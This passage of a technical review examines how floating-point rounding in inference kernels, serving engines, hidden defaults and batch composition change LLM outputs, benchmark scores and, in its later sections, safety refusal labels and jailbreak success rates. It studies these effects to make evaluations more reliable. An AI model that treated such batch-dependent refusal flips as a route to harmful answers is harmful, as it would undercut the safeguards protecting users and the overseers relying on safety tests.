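Chen then removed the suspected cause by setting all the scales to powers of two. Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, just as multiplying a decimal number by 0.01 only moves the decimal point. No digits are lost, except for extremely large or small values, so the order of the two multiplications doesn't affect the result. With these scales, the kernels returned identical bits in all 448 layers. Chen had registered this prediction for the smaller model before comparing any kernels, but had already seen an earlier result for the larger one.

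To test whole texts, Chen rounded every weight scale to the nearest power of two and left the integers and activation scales unchanged. After this change, the kernels produced the same text for all 8 continuations at 1.7B and all 16 at 8B. Changing one of the two scales is enough because multiplying by a power of two loses no digits. Only multiplying by the other scale can lose digits, and it loses the same ones in either order.

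The matching texts alone would be weaker evidence. Rounding a scale to a power of two can change it by up to a third, so these models were noticeably different from the originals, and Chen did not check whether they still wrote sensible text. A damaged model that keeps repeating itself might have wide margins and produce matching output for that reason. The layer test avoids this problem because it compares the bits directly.

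There is strong evidence that the difference arises after the sum, but it is less certain which operation causes it. Chen also compared the two orders of multiplication on 200,000 random samples and saw no difference in bfloat16. At a rate of five per million, we would expect only one difference in that many samples, so the result neither supports nor undermines the explanation.

Even when power-of-two scales made the INT8 kernels match, SGLang and vLLM produced the same continuation in only one of eight cases, because the engines also differ in attention and other operations.

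### The contrast with FP8

FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, takes as much memory as INT8, but its sums are not exact because the totals are floating-point numbers that the kernel has to round as it adds. Chen compared CUTLASS with PyTorch's own FP8 multiplication on random matrices, and lengthened the sums from 512 to 32,768 terms.

| | Sums of 512 terms | Sums of 32,768 terms |
|---|---|---|
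| FP8 outputs that differed | 8.2% | 52.7% |
| FP8 outputs at least two spacings apart | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Largest relative difference in FP8 | 9% | 125% |

The last two rows leave out values close to zero. In the matching INT8 test, 2 to 8 outputs per million differed at any length, none by more than one spacing. The share of FP8 outputs that differed grew roughly with the square root of the number of terms, as the typical size of a rounding error does when errors accumulate at random.

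The INT8 test produced only 18 differing outputs, too few to rule out a doubling over that range. The FP8 test used different inputs and a different pair of kernels, so the gap is not a fair measure of how much worse FP8 is. Part of the gap may come from the hardware, because the RTX 4090 belongs to the same generation as the L40S, whose tensor cores keep only 13 binary places when they add FP8 products. Chen did not measure how many tokens flip in an FP8 model.

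### From rounding to tokens

Chen counted flips by running both kernels on the same fixed text, a method called teacher forcing, and comparing the token each produced at every position. Because the text was fixed, an early flip could not affect later ones. Across 64 texts of 256 tokens, the kernels produced different tokens at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%.

Over 70% of flips occurred in the tenth of positions with the smallest logit margins, where 34% of positions flipped. No position with a margin above about 9 flipped. The margin predicted flips with a ROC-AUC of 0.942, which means that a randomly chosen flipped position has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 94% of the time.

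The margin is much better at ranking positions by risk than at predicting whether any one of them will flip. Even in the riskiest tenth, two thirds of positions did not flip. Chen also converted margins into flip probabilities and tested them on held-out prompts. The probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0352, compared with 0.0440 for predicting the average flip rate at every position.

A flip rate of 4.7% is high when the initial differences are one spacing each, in about three numbers per token. Quantisation may amplify these differences, though Chen did not test this. Before each INT8 multiplication, the engine rounds every activation to a whole number of steps. If one kernel leads to an activation of 2.495 steps and the other to 2.510, the engine rounds them to 2 and 3, which turns a gap of 0.015 steps into a whole step.

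The flip rate also gives a rough idea of how often whole texts should match. If each token had an independent 4.7% chance of flipping, the chance that 64 tokens in a row agree would be

0.953⁶⁴ ≈ 0.046

or about 5%. With eight prompts, there would be no match at all about 69% of the time, so Chen's 0 of 8 is unsurprising. For 256 tokens, the chance of a match falls to about 5 in a million, which fits the result of 0 of 64.

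Flips are only approximately independent, because some texts contain many close calls and others few. If half the texts had no flips and the other half had flips at 9.4% of positions, the average would still be 4.7%, but about half of all 64-token texts would match instead of 5%.

The calculation also treats teacher forcing and generation as equivalent. Under teacher forcing, the engine scored all positions in one prefill pass, whereas during generation it wrote one token at a time. Chen found that the first flip under teacher forcing was not where the generated texts first diverged. With the kernel unchanged, switching between the two modes changed the preferred token at 8.6% of positions, nearly twice as many as swapping the kernel did. With power-of-two scales, the preferred token still changed at 2.9% of positions, and Chen could not find the cause.

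### How far Chen's results reach

These results come from one GPU, one model family, one engine version and one pair of INT8 kernels. *The Integer Alibi* has a single author, and its code was still private when the preprint came out. Chen used logs to confirm which kernel ran in the teacher-forced comparison, but not in the other experiments. The layer tests used a large block of tokens, as in prefill, and did not cover decode. Chen planned to vary the batch size and test task quality, but did neither. The preprint turns its controls into a seven-check procedure for comparing kernels, but Chen did not try the procedure on a deliberately broken kernel.

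Chen ran no safety tests either. The 4.7% comes from a small model continuing Wikipedia passages. It is weak evidence of how often a refusal would change, because margins may be much wider or narrower where a model decides whether to refuse.

### Swapping the attention kernel

In a similar experiment on attention, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 256 grade-school maths questions in vLLM, then switched from the FlashAttention kernels to those of another library, FlashInfer, and kept the other settings fixed. With a limit of 512 tokens per answer, the text of 55.1% of answers changed. Repeated runs with the same kernels differed on only 0.86% of prompts, so the switch caused nearly all of the change. With a limit of 256 tokens, the share of answers that changed was 52.0% for Qwen3-8B, 39.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.0% for Mistral-7B.

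These rates are far below Chen's 4.7%. About half of Qwen3-8B's answers stayed identical for up to 256 tokens, which corresponds to a flip rate of around 0.3% per token. The difference may come from the model, the number format or the prompts, since a Wikipedia passage can continue in more ways than a simple calculation. The long matching stretches in *LLM-42*, where only the batch changed, also point to a lower rate. Chen's figure is therefore not a general estimate of the flip rate after a kernel swap.

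Qwen3-8B answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. Verma does not treat this six-question difference as evidence that either library is better. Changing a setting can affect the text as much as changing the kernel. When Verma turned on prefix caching, which lets the engine reuse stored results for the start of a prompt, 51.5% of Qwen3-8B's texts changed in a similar test.

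Earlier comparisons of FlashAttention with standard attention, such as those by Golden and colleagues and in *FlashAttention-3*, measured numerical error rather than changes in text. Kernel developers still work this way. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) checks two attention kernels for NVIDIA's newest GPUs against an FP32 calculation. Both pass if each output a and its reference value b satisfy

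|a − b| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |b|

For an output of 1, this allows an error of 0.02, more than two bfloat16 spacings. Such a test can catch faulty kernels, but it cannot show that two kernels will produce the same text. Chen's INT8 kernels never differed by more than one spacing on the same inputs, so they would easily pass this test against each other, yet none of the texts generated with them matched.

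### Rounding inside and between kernels

Chen traced a difference to the last steps of one type of kernel. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, asked a related question about all the main operations in a model: does the error arise inside the kernel, or when the kernel rounds its result to 16 bits? They recorded the inputs to each operation during an FP32 run and replayed them in three ways:

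- **Reference:** everything in FP32.
- **Ordinary kernel:** vLLM's usual bfloat16 version.
- **Control:** inputs and outputs rounded to bfloat16, but all arithmetic in between in FP32.

Let E be the mean squared error of the ordinary kernel against the reference, T the same error for the control, and L the mean squared difference between the ordinary kernel and the control. Zhu and colleagues estimate the share of the error that comes from arithmetic inside the kernel as

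(E − T + L) / 2E

The share is the average of two estimates. The first, (E − T)/E, is the fraction of the error that disappears when FP32 arithmetic replaces the kernel's own. The second, L/E, is how far that replacement moves the result, as a fraction of the error. If E is 100, T is 98 and L is 4, the estimates are 2% and 4%, so the share is 3%.

The share was negligible for almost every operation, including matrix multiplication and normalisation, but not for attention. A fused attention kernel performs two matrix multiplications, and it has to round its softmax weights to 16 bits before the second because 16-bit tensor cores require 16-bit inputs. Zhu and colleagues also found that vLLM's Triton attention kernel used TF32 by default, even in a nominally FP32 run.

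They then tested how rounding between kernels affects a whole model. They computed everything in FP32, but cut each kernel's output to a chosen number of fraction bits before passing it to the next kernel. On 200 medical exam questions, fewer answers changed as they kept more bits, and the answers became almost completely stable well before they kept all 23 bits.

In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues compared complete number formats on 4,500 questions from medicine, law and finance. They ran five models on an A100, an H100 and an AMD MI300X, and counted how many final answers differed from those of an FP32 run on the H100.

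| Format | Answers that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8.0 to 16.5% |
| FP16 | 3.8 to 6.0% |
| TF32 | 2.0 to 3.8% |
| FP32 | about 0.1% or less |

These figures measure differences from FP32, so two bfloat16 kernels could disagree with each other more or less often than the figures suggest. They also count an answer as changed if the model ran out of tokens or gave no readable choice. When Zhu and colleagues read the responses, they found that many of the changed answers, especially at higher precision, came from questions where the responses went back and forth between options.

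Such changes can leave an average score unchanged. In one test, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 1,273 medical questions twice with the same 4-bit weights, once using ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and once using FP32. About 185 answers changed, but accuracy was 72.43% in both runs.

The paper's own method, HEAL, adds precision where rounding does the most damage. It keeps the results passed between most kernels in FP32. For attention, it stores the queries, keys and values as 16-bit integers with scales, which use their bits better than a 16-bit floating-point format does. For matrix multiplication, it splits each activation into two FP16 numbers, one for the main part and one for what rounding would have discarded. HEAL cut the share of changed answers to 0.1% or less, but each token took about twice as long as in bfloat16.

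When two kernels disagree, the difference has to start inside them, for example with a different order of addition, because identical FP32 totals would round to the same 16-bit number. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies strictly in the rounding between kernels, but this overstates the role of rounding in the disagreement. Most of the error they measured is rounding that two bfloat16 kernels would share. Higher precision makes a flip less likely, while a fixed order of arithmetic removes the initial difference.

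Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs and found both effects. In ordinary bfloat16, a median of about 85% of problems produced different tokens on at least one pair of GPU types. They then tested Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths problems. With FP32 arithmetic but no fixed order of addition, 0.23% of problems still differed. When they also fixed the order in the linear layers, one problem (0.08%) still differed. The difference arose at a single token, where the H100 computed an exact tie between two candidates, while the A100 and L40S put one ahead by 0.0000038. Cooper and colleagues traced this to the attention kernel in the model's first layer, which they had not changed.

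## Experiments that compare whole serving stacks

Moving a model to another server usually changes many kernels at once, and often the settings too. Yuan and colleagues kept the engine and its settings fixed and varied the hardware, batch size and number format. Within each format, the changes they saw came almost entirely from rounding. Pape and colleagues changed the engine and found larger gaps, but hidden settings explain much of the largest gaps.

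### One engine on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding. For each number format, they tried all twelve combinations of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The number of GPUs matters because it changes how the engine splits some of the sums. Two models were small reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048.

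The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition maths problems), MATH500 (500 maths problems) and three levels of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The table gives results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and one chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model and benchmark | Format | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of answer length (tokens) | Problems with differing texts | Average position of first difference (token) |
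|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME'24 | bfloat16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 100% | 46 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 100% | 430 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH500 | bfloat16 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% | 65 |
| | FP16 | 1.12 | 2,090 | 86.0% | 395 |
| | FP32 | 0.12 | 139 | 5.8% | 1,826 |
| Llama 8B, MATH500 | bfloat16 | 0.94 | 124 | 77.6% | 38 |
| | FP16 | 0.34 | 41 | 36.0% | 285 |
| | FP32 | 0.13 | 3 | 9.2% | 1,510 |

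A problem counts as differing unless all twelve texts are identical, so two configurations compared alone would agree more often and for longer. (For DeepSeek 7B on MATH500 in FP32, the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.) Even in FP32, 24% and 30% of the two reasoning models' answers differed on the hardest programming tasks, although the standard deviation of accuracy was only about half a point.

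Yuan and colleagues summarise the AIME result as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both numbers are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configuration is larger. On the A100s alone, the bfloat16 score ranged from 36.67% to 53.33%, or from 11 to 16 problems out of 30. One problem is worth 3.33 points. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be

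√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or 9.1 points. The measured 9.15 is therefore about what we would expect if every problem were a coin toss.

In a second test, which used random sampling at temperature 0.7 and 64 answers per problem, the average bfloat16 score on the A100s ranged only from 54.17% to 55.16% across batch sizes and GPU counts. These settings affected which answer greedy decoding produced but hardly changed how often the model solved the problems.

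To compare the settings, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the texts diverged. Its standard deviation was typically 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in bfloat16 and about 0.04 to 0.09 in FP16. In bfloat16, the probability varied slightly more between configurations on A100s than between those on L40S cards for every model and benchmark. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100.

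In 18 of 20 bfloat16 comparisons, probabilities were more consistent across different types and numbers of GPUs when the batch size was 32 than when it was 8. The paper suggests that small batches accumulate more rounding error, but does not test this. Another possible explanation is that the kernels used on different GPU setups divide small jobs less similarly than large ones.

None of these patterns held reliably for accuracy. On AIME, the DeepSeek 7B score varied about twice as much on the L40S as on the A100, although probabilities varied more on the A100. Chance largely determines whether a small shift in probabilities changes which token the model picks, and whether that token changes the final answer.

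All four models are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding difference could change which ones. Verma ran one prompt in five different batches and repeated the test five times. Qwen3-8B, a dense model, produced the same text every time, while the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 3.8 different texts per test. This is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways and an earlier run of the same test gave two texts for Qwen3-8B.

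### Five engines against a reference

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Hugging Face transformers. They ran each engine on one H100 in FP16, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and formatted the prompts themselves so that the engines' own templates would not interfere. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Evaluators use the other engines because they are faster than transformers. On Qwen3 30B, SGLang generated 137 tokens per second, compared with 12 for transformers.

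The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school maths questions), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench. The largest gap was 16.60 points on GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% on transformers and 61.87% on Ollama. Each model's scores varied by at most 1.37 points on SimpleQA Verified and by 2.57 to 5.71 points on LiveCodeBench.

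The next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score for each model, with and without Ollama and LMDeploy.

| Model | GSM8K, all six | GSM8K, without Ollama and LMDeploy | GPQA, all six | GPQA, without Ollama and LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 0.38 | 3.54 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16.60 | 0.23 | 8.59 | 2.53 |
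| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | at most 0.38 | 3.45 | 3.45 |

Without those two engines, the spread on GSM8K falls from 16.60 points to 0.23, or three questions. The GPQA spreads are larger in percentage points but amount to only about five to ten questions.

Like refusal rates, accuracy gaps understate how many answers change. Suppose that, in a test of N questions, a new engine turns a right answers wrong and b wrong answers right. Then

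gap in accuracy = |a − b| / N

share of questions whose result changes = (a + b) / N

The accuracy gap between two stacks can never exceed the share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong. The disagreement rate that Pape and colleagues report is higher still, because it also includes wrong answers replaced by different wrong answers. For DeepSeek 7B, Ollama and transformers gave different answers to 361 of the GSM8K questions (27.37%), while the number of correct answers fell by 219. So at most 71 answers went from wrong to right, and at least 219 went from right to wrong. Rounding alone would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

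Despite these differences, the five models ranked in the same order as on transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek 7B answered one more question correctly than Qwen3 4B. On transformers, it answered five fewer.

### Hidden defaults behind the largest gaps

Pape and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of an engine at a time. The two defaults with the largest effects on GSM8K were Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1 and an extra start token, a marker that opens the text. Ollama added this token even with the option that should leave prompts unchanged, and LMDeploy added it for DeepSeek 7B. The prompt template for these models already includes a start token, so the model probably read two in a row.

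| Engine and model | Original GSM8K score | Without the extra start token | Without the penalty | Score on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | 61.87 | 69.22 | 73.54 | 78.47 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 82.64 | 75.97 | 84.23 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | 73.54 | 78.24 | no penalty to remove | 78.47 |

Removing the start token from LMDeploy closed its gap to within three questions. For Llama on Ollama, the effects of the two corrections add up to 10.01 points, almost exactly the 9.93-point gap. For DeepSeek they add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap, so the effects must overlap or something else must partly offset them. The paper gives no result with both defaults removed, so we can't tell what share of the gap each one caused.

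The repetition penalty changes logits much more than rounding does. In its usual form, it divides a positive logit by 1.1 if the token has recently appeared. This lowers a logit of 20 by about 1.8, to 18.2, while neighbouring FP16 numbers of that size are 0.016 apart. The penalty also always discourages repetition, but a maths solution has to repeat numbers from earlier lines. When Pape and colleagues removed the penalty, Qwen3 4B's accuracy stayed the same, though some individual answers changed.

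Two further checks point to a systematic cause. The spread between engines for DeepSeek 7B was 17.21 points on an L40 GPU, close to the 16.60 on the H100, and it barely changed with random sampling at temperature 0.7. Sampling tends to average out rounding effects, as it did on AIME, but it does not remove a fixed penalty or an extra token.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared five ways of running three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, served as a control because it sent prompts to the same copy of the model that transformers used, with the same kernels. Under greedy decoding, LangChain still changed Llama 3.2 1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points because it handled the prompts differently. Ollama changed them by 5.5 points, and vLLM,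 which uses different kernels, changed them by 0.1.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, vLLM's scores differed from those of transformers by an average of 2.5 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels, but a difference in the default repetition penalty is a more likely cause. According to their list of defaults, transformers applies a penalty of 1.1 to this model and vLLM applies none, and the greedy settings they describe do not override this. Neither stack applies a penalty to the other two models, and on those the two stacks' scores almost matched. Ollama, which also applies a penalty of 1.1, was closer to transformers on Qwen than vLLM was, even though it uses different kernels and a converted copy of the weights.

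The same list shows that leaving every setting at its default can badly distort an evaluation. By default, the tested version of vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. When Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it scored 1.36% with a limit of 16 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

### Smaller shifts from optimisations

Pape and colleagues also switched off several optimisations that should not change the mathematical result. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy across three models, with the number of questions in brackets.

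| Change | GSM8K, in points | GPQA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching off | −1.06 to +0.46 (−14 to +6) | −1.01 to +3.54 (−2 to +7) |
| CUDA graphs off | 0 to +0.15 (0 to +2) | −1.52 to +1.52 (−3 to +3) |
| LMDeploy's tie-breaking made consistent | −0.45 to +0.06 (−6 to +1) | −3.54 to 0 (−7 to 0) |

One GPQA question is worth about 0.51 points, so the largest shift is seven questions. No change consistently raised or lowered scores. For DeepSeek 7B on GPQA, switching off prefix caching raised the score by seven questions on Ollama and lowered it by one on llama.cpp.

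A net change of seven can easily arise by chance. If 50 answers switch between right and wrong at random, the typical net change is √50, or about seven. The paper reports a standard deviation of zero for most scores over twelve random seeds, but this only shows that the stack gives the same results each time under greedy decoding, not how far the score would move after another small change in rounding. In a few cases, results varied even on the same stack. The GPQA score of Qwen3 Thinking 30B on vLLM had a standard deviation of 2.56 points across seeds, so two runs would typically differ by about 3.6 points. That is roughly the whole spread between the engines' average scores for that model.

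The cause of the CUDA graph result is also unclear. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernel launches so that the GPU can replay it with less overhead. Replaying the same kernels should give the same bits, so any shift probably comes from something else that changes with the setting, such as which operations the compiler fuses. Pape and colleagues list accumulation precision as another cause, because llama.cpp and Ollama keep running totals in FP32 during matrix multiplication. They don't report its effect separately, and many other 16-bit kernels also keep running totals in FP32.

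In tests of vLLM on five models and five tasks, Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Detail*, varied the attention kernel, prefix caching and chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. They also found that such options can affect accuracy, though not uniformly, and that the choice of model matters more for the overall trade-offs between accuracy, speed and energy.

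The text of many answers can change while the benchmark score barely changes. When Verma turned on prefix caching in vLLM, 41.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 200 GSM8K prompts changed. In a separate test of the same model and engine, Pape and colleagues found that turning prefix caching off changed the GSM8K score by 0.46 points.

### Why reasoning models diverge more

Reasoning models write much longer answers, which makes a complete match far less likely. If each token has an independent 0.3% chance of flipping, roughly the rate implied by the attention-kernel swap on Qwen3-8B, a 300-token answer has a 41% chance of staying identical. A 3,000-token chain of thought has a chance of about one in 8,000.

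Reasoning models' narrow margins also contribute. These margins may exist because there are many equally good ways to start the next step of an argument. The reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested did not consistently show more numerical noise than the chat models. On MATH500, the top token's probability varied by 0.39 and 0.34 percentage points in the two reasoning models on A100s, and by 0.31 and 0.53 in the two chat models. Pape and colleagues found larger numerical differences in reasoning models, but their comparison includes engines with hidden defaults, which may account for some of the differences.

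The two studies also seem to disagree about when the texts diverge. Pape and colleagues report that reasoning models diverge much earlier, but one of their measures divides the position of the first difference by the length of the longer answer, so longer answers score lower even if the flip occurs at the same token. In the MATH500 results from Yuan and colleagues, the chat model Llama 8B diverged earliest, at token 38 on average. Reasoning models stand out in those results because more text follows the flip, so the two answers can drift further apart.

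That drift is largest in answer length. On AIME, the length of bfloat16 answers varied by about 9,000 tokens in both reasoning models, and by 211 and 119 tokens in the chat models, which had a much lower token limit. Greedy decoding can cause some reasoning models to get stuck repeating text, as Pape and colleagues note for DeepSeek 7B. A single flip could cause a difference of many thousands of tokens if one configuration enters such a loop and runs to the 32,768-token limit while another stops normally.

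A model can reach the same answer through a different chain of thought. On MATH500, almost all of DeepSeek 7B's bfloat16 outputs diverged, but accuracy varied by only about one point. The final answer is most likely to change on questions that the model solves only some of the time, which is why AIME and GPQA scores vary much more than GSM8K scores.

### What a change of engine cannot isolate

Each engine has its own kernels, tokeniser, default settings, sampling code and caching, and sometimes its own file format for the weights. Switching engines changes all of these at once. The 16.60-point spread is therefore a real risk for anyone who moves a model between engines, but it does not measure the effect of the kernels alone.

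The spreads without Ollama and LMDeploy are a better guide to the effect of kernels, but even these may include differences in defaults that nobody has found. Pape and colleagues switched features off one at a time, but they never aligned every default and then compared the kernels alone. They also found an 8.9-point difference between engines in a jailbreak test but did not break it down by cause, so it too may partly reflect defaults.

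The main comparison uses a batch size of one, so it excludes the rounding changes caused by varying load on a busy server. In a smaller test, batches of four changed the GSM8K scores of transformers, vLLM and SGLang by less than half a point. The comparison also covers only one version of each engine, and a later release could change its kernels or defaults.

### How rarely papers report their engine

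Most readers of a published benchmark score cannot check for these problems. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and found 9,018 that ran open-weight language models to generate text.

Of these, 2,257 released no code, and only 820 of them (36%) named the engine they used. The other 1,437 papers, about 16% of the total, neither released code nor named an engine. Another 6,098 papers linked directly to a GitHub repository, but 460 of the repositories were deleted, empty or contained only documentation, and 1,778 did not specify which software packages the code needed. That leaves 3,860 papers, or 43% of the total, with a usable repository and some description of its software environment. Even that description may omit version numbers, so another researcher may still run different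 kernels.

A language model did the sorting, so the counts are approximate. Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the model on 88% of decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about engine names.

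## Tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance

Refusals need a closer look than benchmark scores because even one harmful answer to a request the model refused in testing can matter. The most direct evidence comes from Kadadekar (May 2026), who compared responses to the same prompts in different batches. The paper combines four studies, all with greedy decoding.

### Refusals in batches of different sizes

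Kadadekar first tested three chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and scored 31,410 responses. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and questions that test for social bias, so a changed safety label did not always mean a changed refusal. The control prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The label assigned by an automatic scorer changed with the batch for 0.51% of safety responses and 0.14% of controls. In a smaller repeat, using prompts selected as more likely to produce changes, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

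Most of these changes appear to be scoring errors, often caused by a rephrased refusal. Only 17 of the 63 responses checked by hand showed a real change in behaviour, so Kadadekar estimates the true rate at about 0.16%.

The estimate of 0.16% is close to the 0.14% for the controls, but it is uncertain because only one reviewer did the checking. Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than refusals, so the controls probably contain fewer scoring errors, and the apparent excess of safety flips may come largely from the scorer.

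The excess also disappeared in a larger test with 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed about as often as control labels (a ratio of 0.94). The rate for safety labels ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. Kadadekar sorted the models into four groups by the type of safety training they had received, and the groups' average rates differed by only 0.28 percentage points. With only 15 models, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

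How often a model's text changed at all when the batch changed was a much better predictor. It had a correlation of 0.909 with the rate of changed safety labels. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a label can change only if the text does. Scoring errors probably add to it, since Kadadekar did not check these labels by hand and a model that often rephrases its refusals gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. The measure is still useful for screening, because comparing two texts takes little compute and needs no scorer, and a model whose text never changes between two batch sizes cannot have changed its refusals.

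### Which way the labels change

The content of other users' requests in a batch might matter as well as their number. To test this, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied which requests ran together, across 14,250 records, and found no detectable overall effect on safety labels. The study could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, almost thirty times the estimated flip rate of 0.16%, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

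Of the 31 labels that did change, 28 moved from safe to unsafe. In the 15-model test, most changes went the other way.

| Test | Changes towards the safe label | Changes towards the unsafe label |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after corrections to the scorer | 18 | 26 |
| 15 models | 159 | 81 |
| Different requests in the same batch | 3 | 28 |

Kadadekar concludes that the direction of the flips depends on the models, which is plausible. Rounding is not inherently biased towards refusal or compliance, but a response can change to compliance only if the model refused in the baseline run. If a model happened to refuse most of its borderline prompts in that run, most of its flips will be towards compliance. A different set of models or a different baseline can give the opposite result.

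Scoring errors could also explain the conflict. If the 15-model test had the same share of errors as the hand-checked sample, about 175 of its 240 changes would be scoring errors, which is enough to reverse the balance. For the test with different requests in the batch, the paper describes the scoring as pattern matching in one place and as a language-model judge in another.

The changes are probably not independent, either. The 15-model test ran the same prompts at several batch sizes, so one borderline prompt could count several times. The 31 changes in the other test came from three conditions, and in each, 89 to 92% were towards the unsafe label. If the same ten or so prompts changed each time, the 31 changes contain little more information than ten would. An operator therefore can't use either test to predict whether batching will make a particular model more or less likely to refuse.

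### The same prompts with batch-invariant kernels

In the remaining study, Kadadekar tested whether the kernels cause these changes by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the three-model test. Each prompt ran in vLLM on an H100, once with the standard kernels and once with batch-invariant ones, which produce bit-identical results for a request regardless of the batch it is in.

| Kernels | Changed labels | Changed texts |
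|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

This is causal evidence because Kadadekar changed the kernels and kept the models, prompts, GPU and engine version the same. If the kernels made no difference, each of the 22 changed labels would have been equally likely to appear with either set, and the chance of all 22 appearing with the standard kernels would be about one in four million. Some of the 22 may again be rephrased refusals, but the 25 changed texts also disappeared with the batch-invariant kernels, and comparing texts doesn't require a scorer. The test does not show which kernel was responsible, because a batch-invariant mode has to replace every kernel whose rounding depends on the batch.

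Kadadekar chose these 55 prompts because their labels had already changed once, so refusals would change far less often on ordinary prompts than the 40% (22 of 55) found here. The other 33 labels did not change again, perhaps because some of the original runs used other hardware. Seven of the 22 changes were not in the same direction as the original change.

Batch-invariant kernels are designed to produce no changes, so the zero mainly confirms that vLLM's version worked and that nothing else in the stack was altering the text. It does not mean that the responses were safer, because a model that answers a harmful request with these kernels will answer it in every batch.

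### Repeated runs on larger models

The kernel test included no model above 3 billion parameters. The closest thing to a replication on larger models is *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. The models ran in vLLM on an A100, in batches of 32. Each model answered every request five times at each temperature, with different random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

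| Model | Requests with mixed labels, greedy decoding | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Under greedy decoding, the random seed does not affect which tokens the model picks, so something else must have changed the responses. Larsen suspects floating-point arithmetic in changing batches, but did not test this by varying the batch or the kernels.

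These rates are at least thirty times Kadadekar's 0.16%, but they measure something different. Larsen counts a request if any of five responses gets a different label, even if the change is only from refusal to partial compliance. The prompts also include many requests for copyrighted text, for which the models' responses were far less consistent than on other topics. According to a different judge, a single greedy response from Llama agreed with the majority of the five 98.7% of the time.

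Some of the mixed labels come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 requests with mixed labels. The judge was much more consistent on Llama, with mixed labels for only one of 643 requests with identical responses. Llama's responses varied on the other 233 requests, and about 44 of these (19%) got mixed labels, although the judge may be less reliable on responses that vary.

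*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, found that 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal labels changed when the same model was run again under greedy decoding. The changes almost cancelled out, so the overall results barely moved. The paper attributes the changes to the make-up of the batches.

For a service that samples at random, rounding is a smaller concern than the sampling itself. In Larsen's test, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the share of requests with mixed labels by a factor of 1.5 to 4.6.

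### Jailbreaks on six serving stacks

As a side test in their engine comparison, Pape and colleagues ran two models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreak resistance. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of prompts that led to a harmful response), averaged over twelve seeds.

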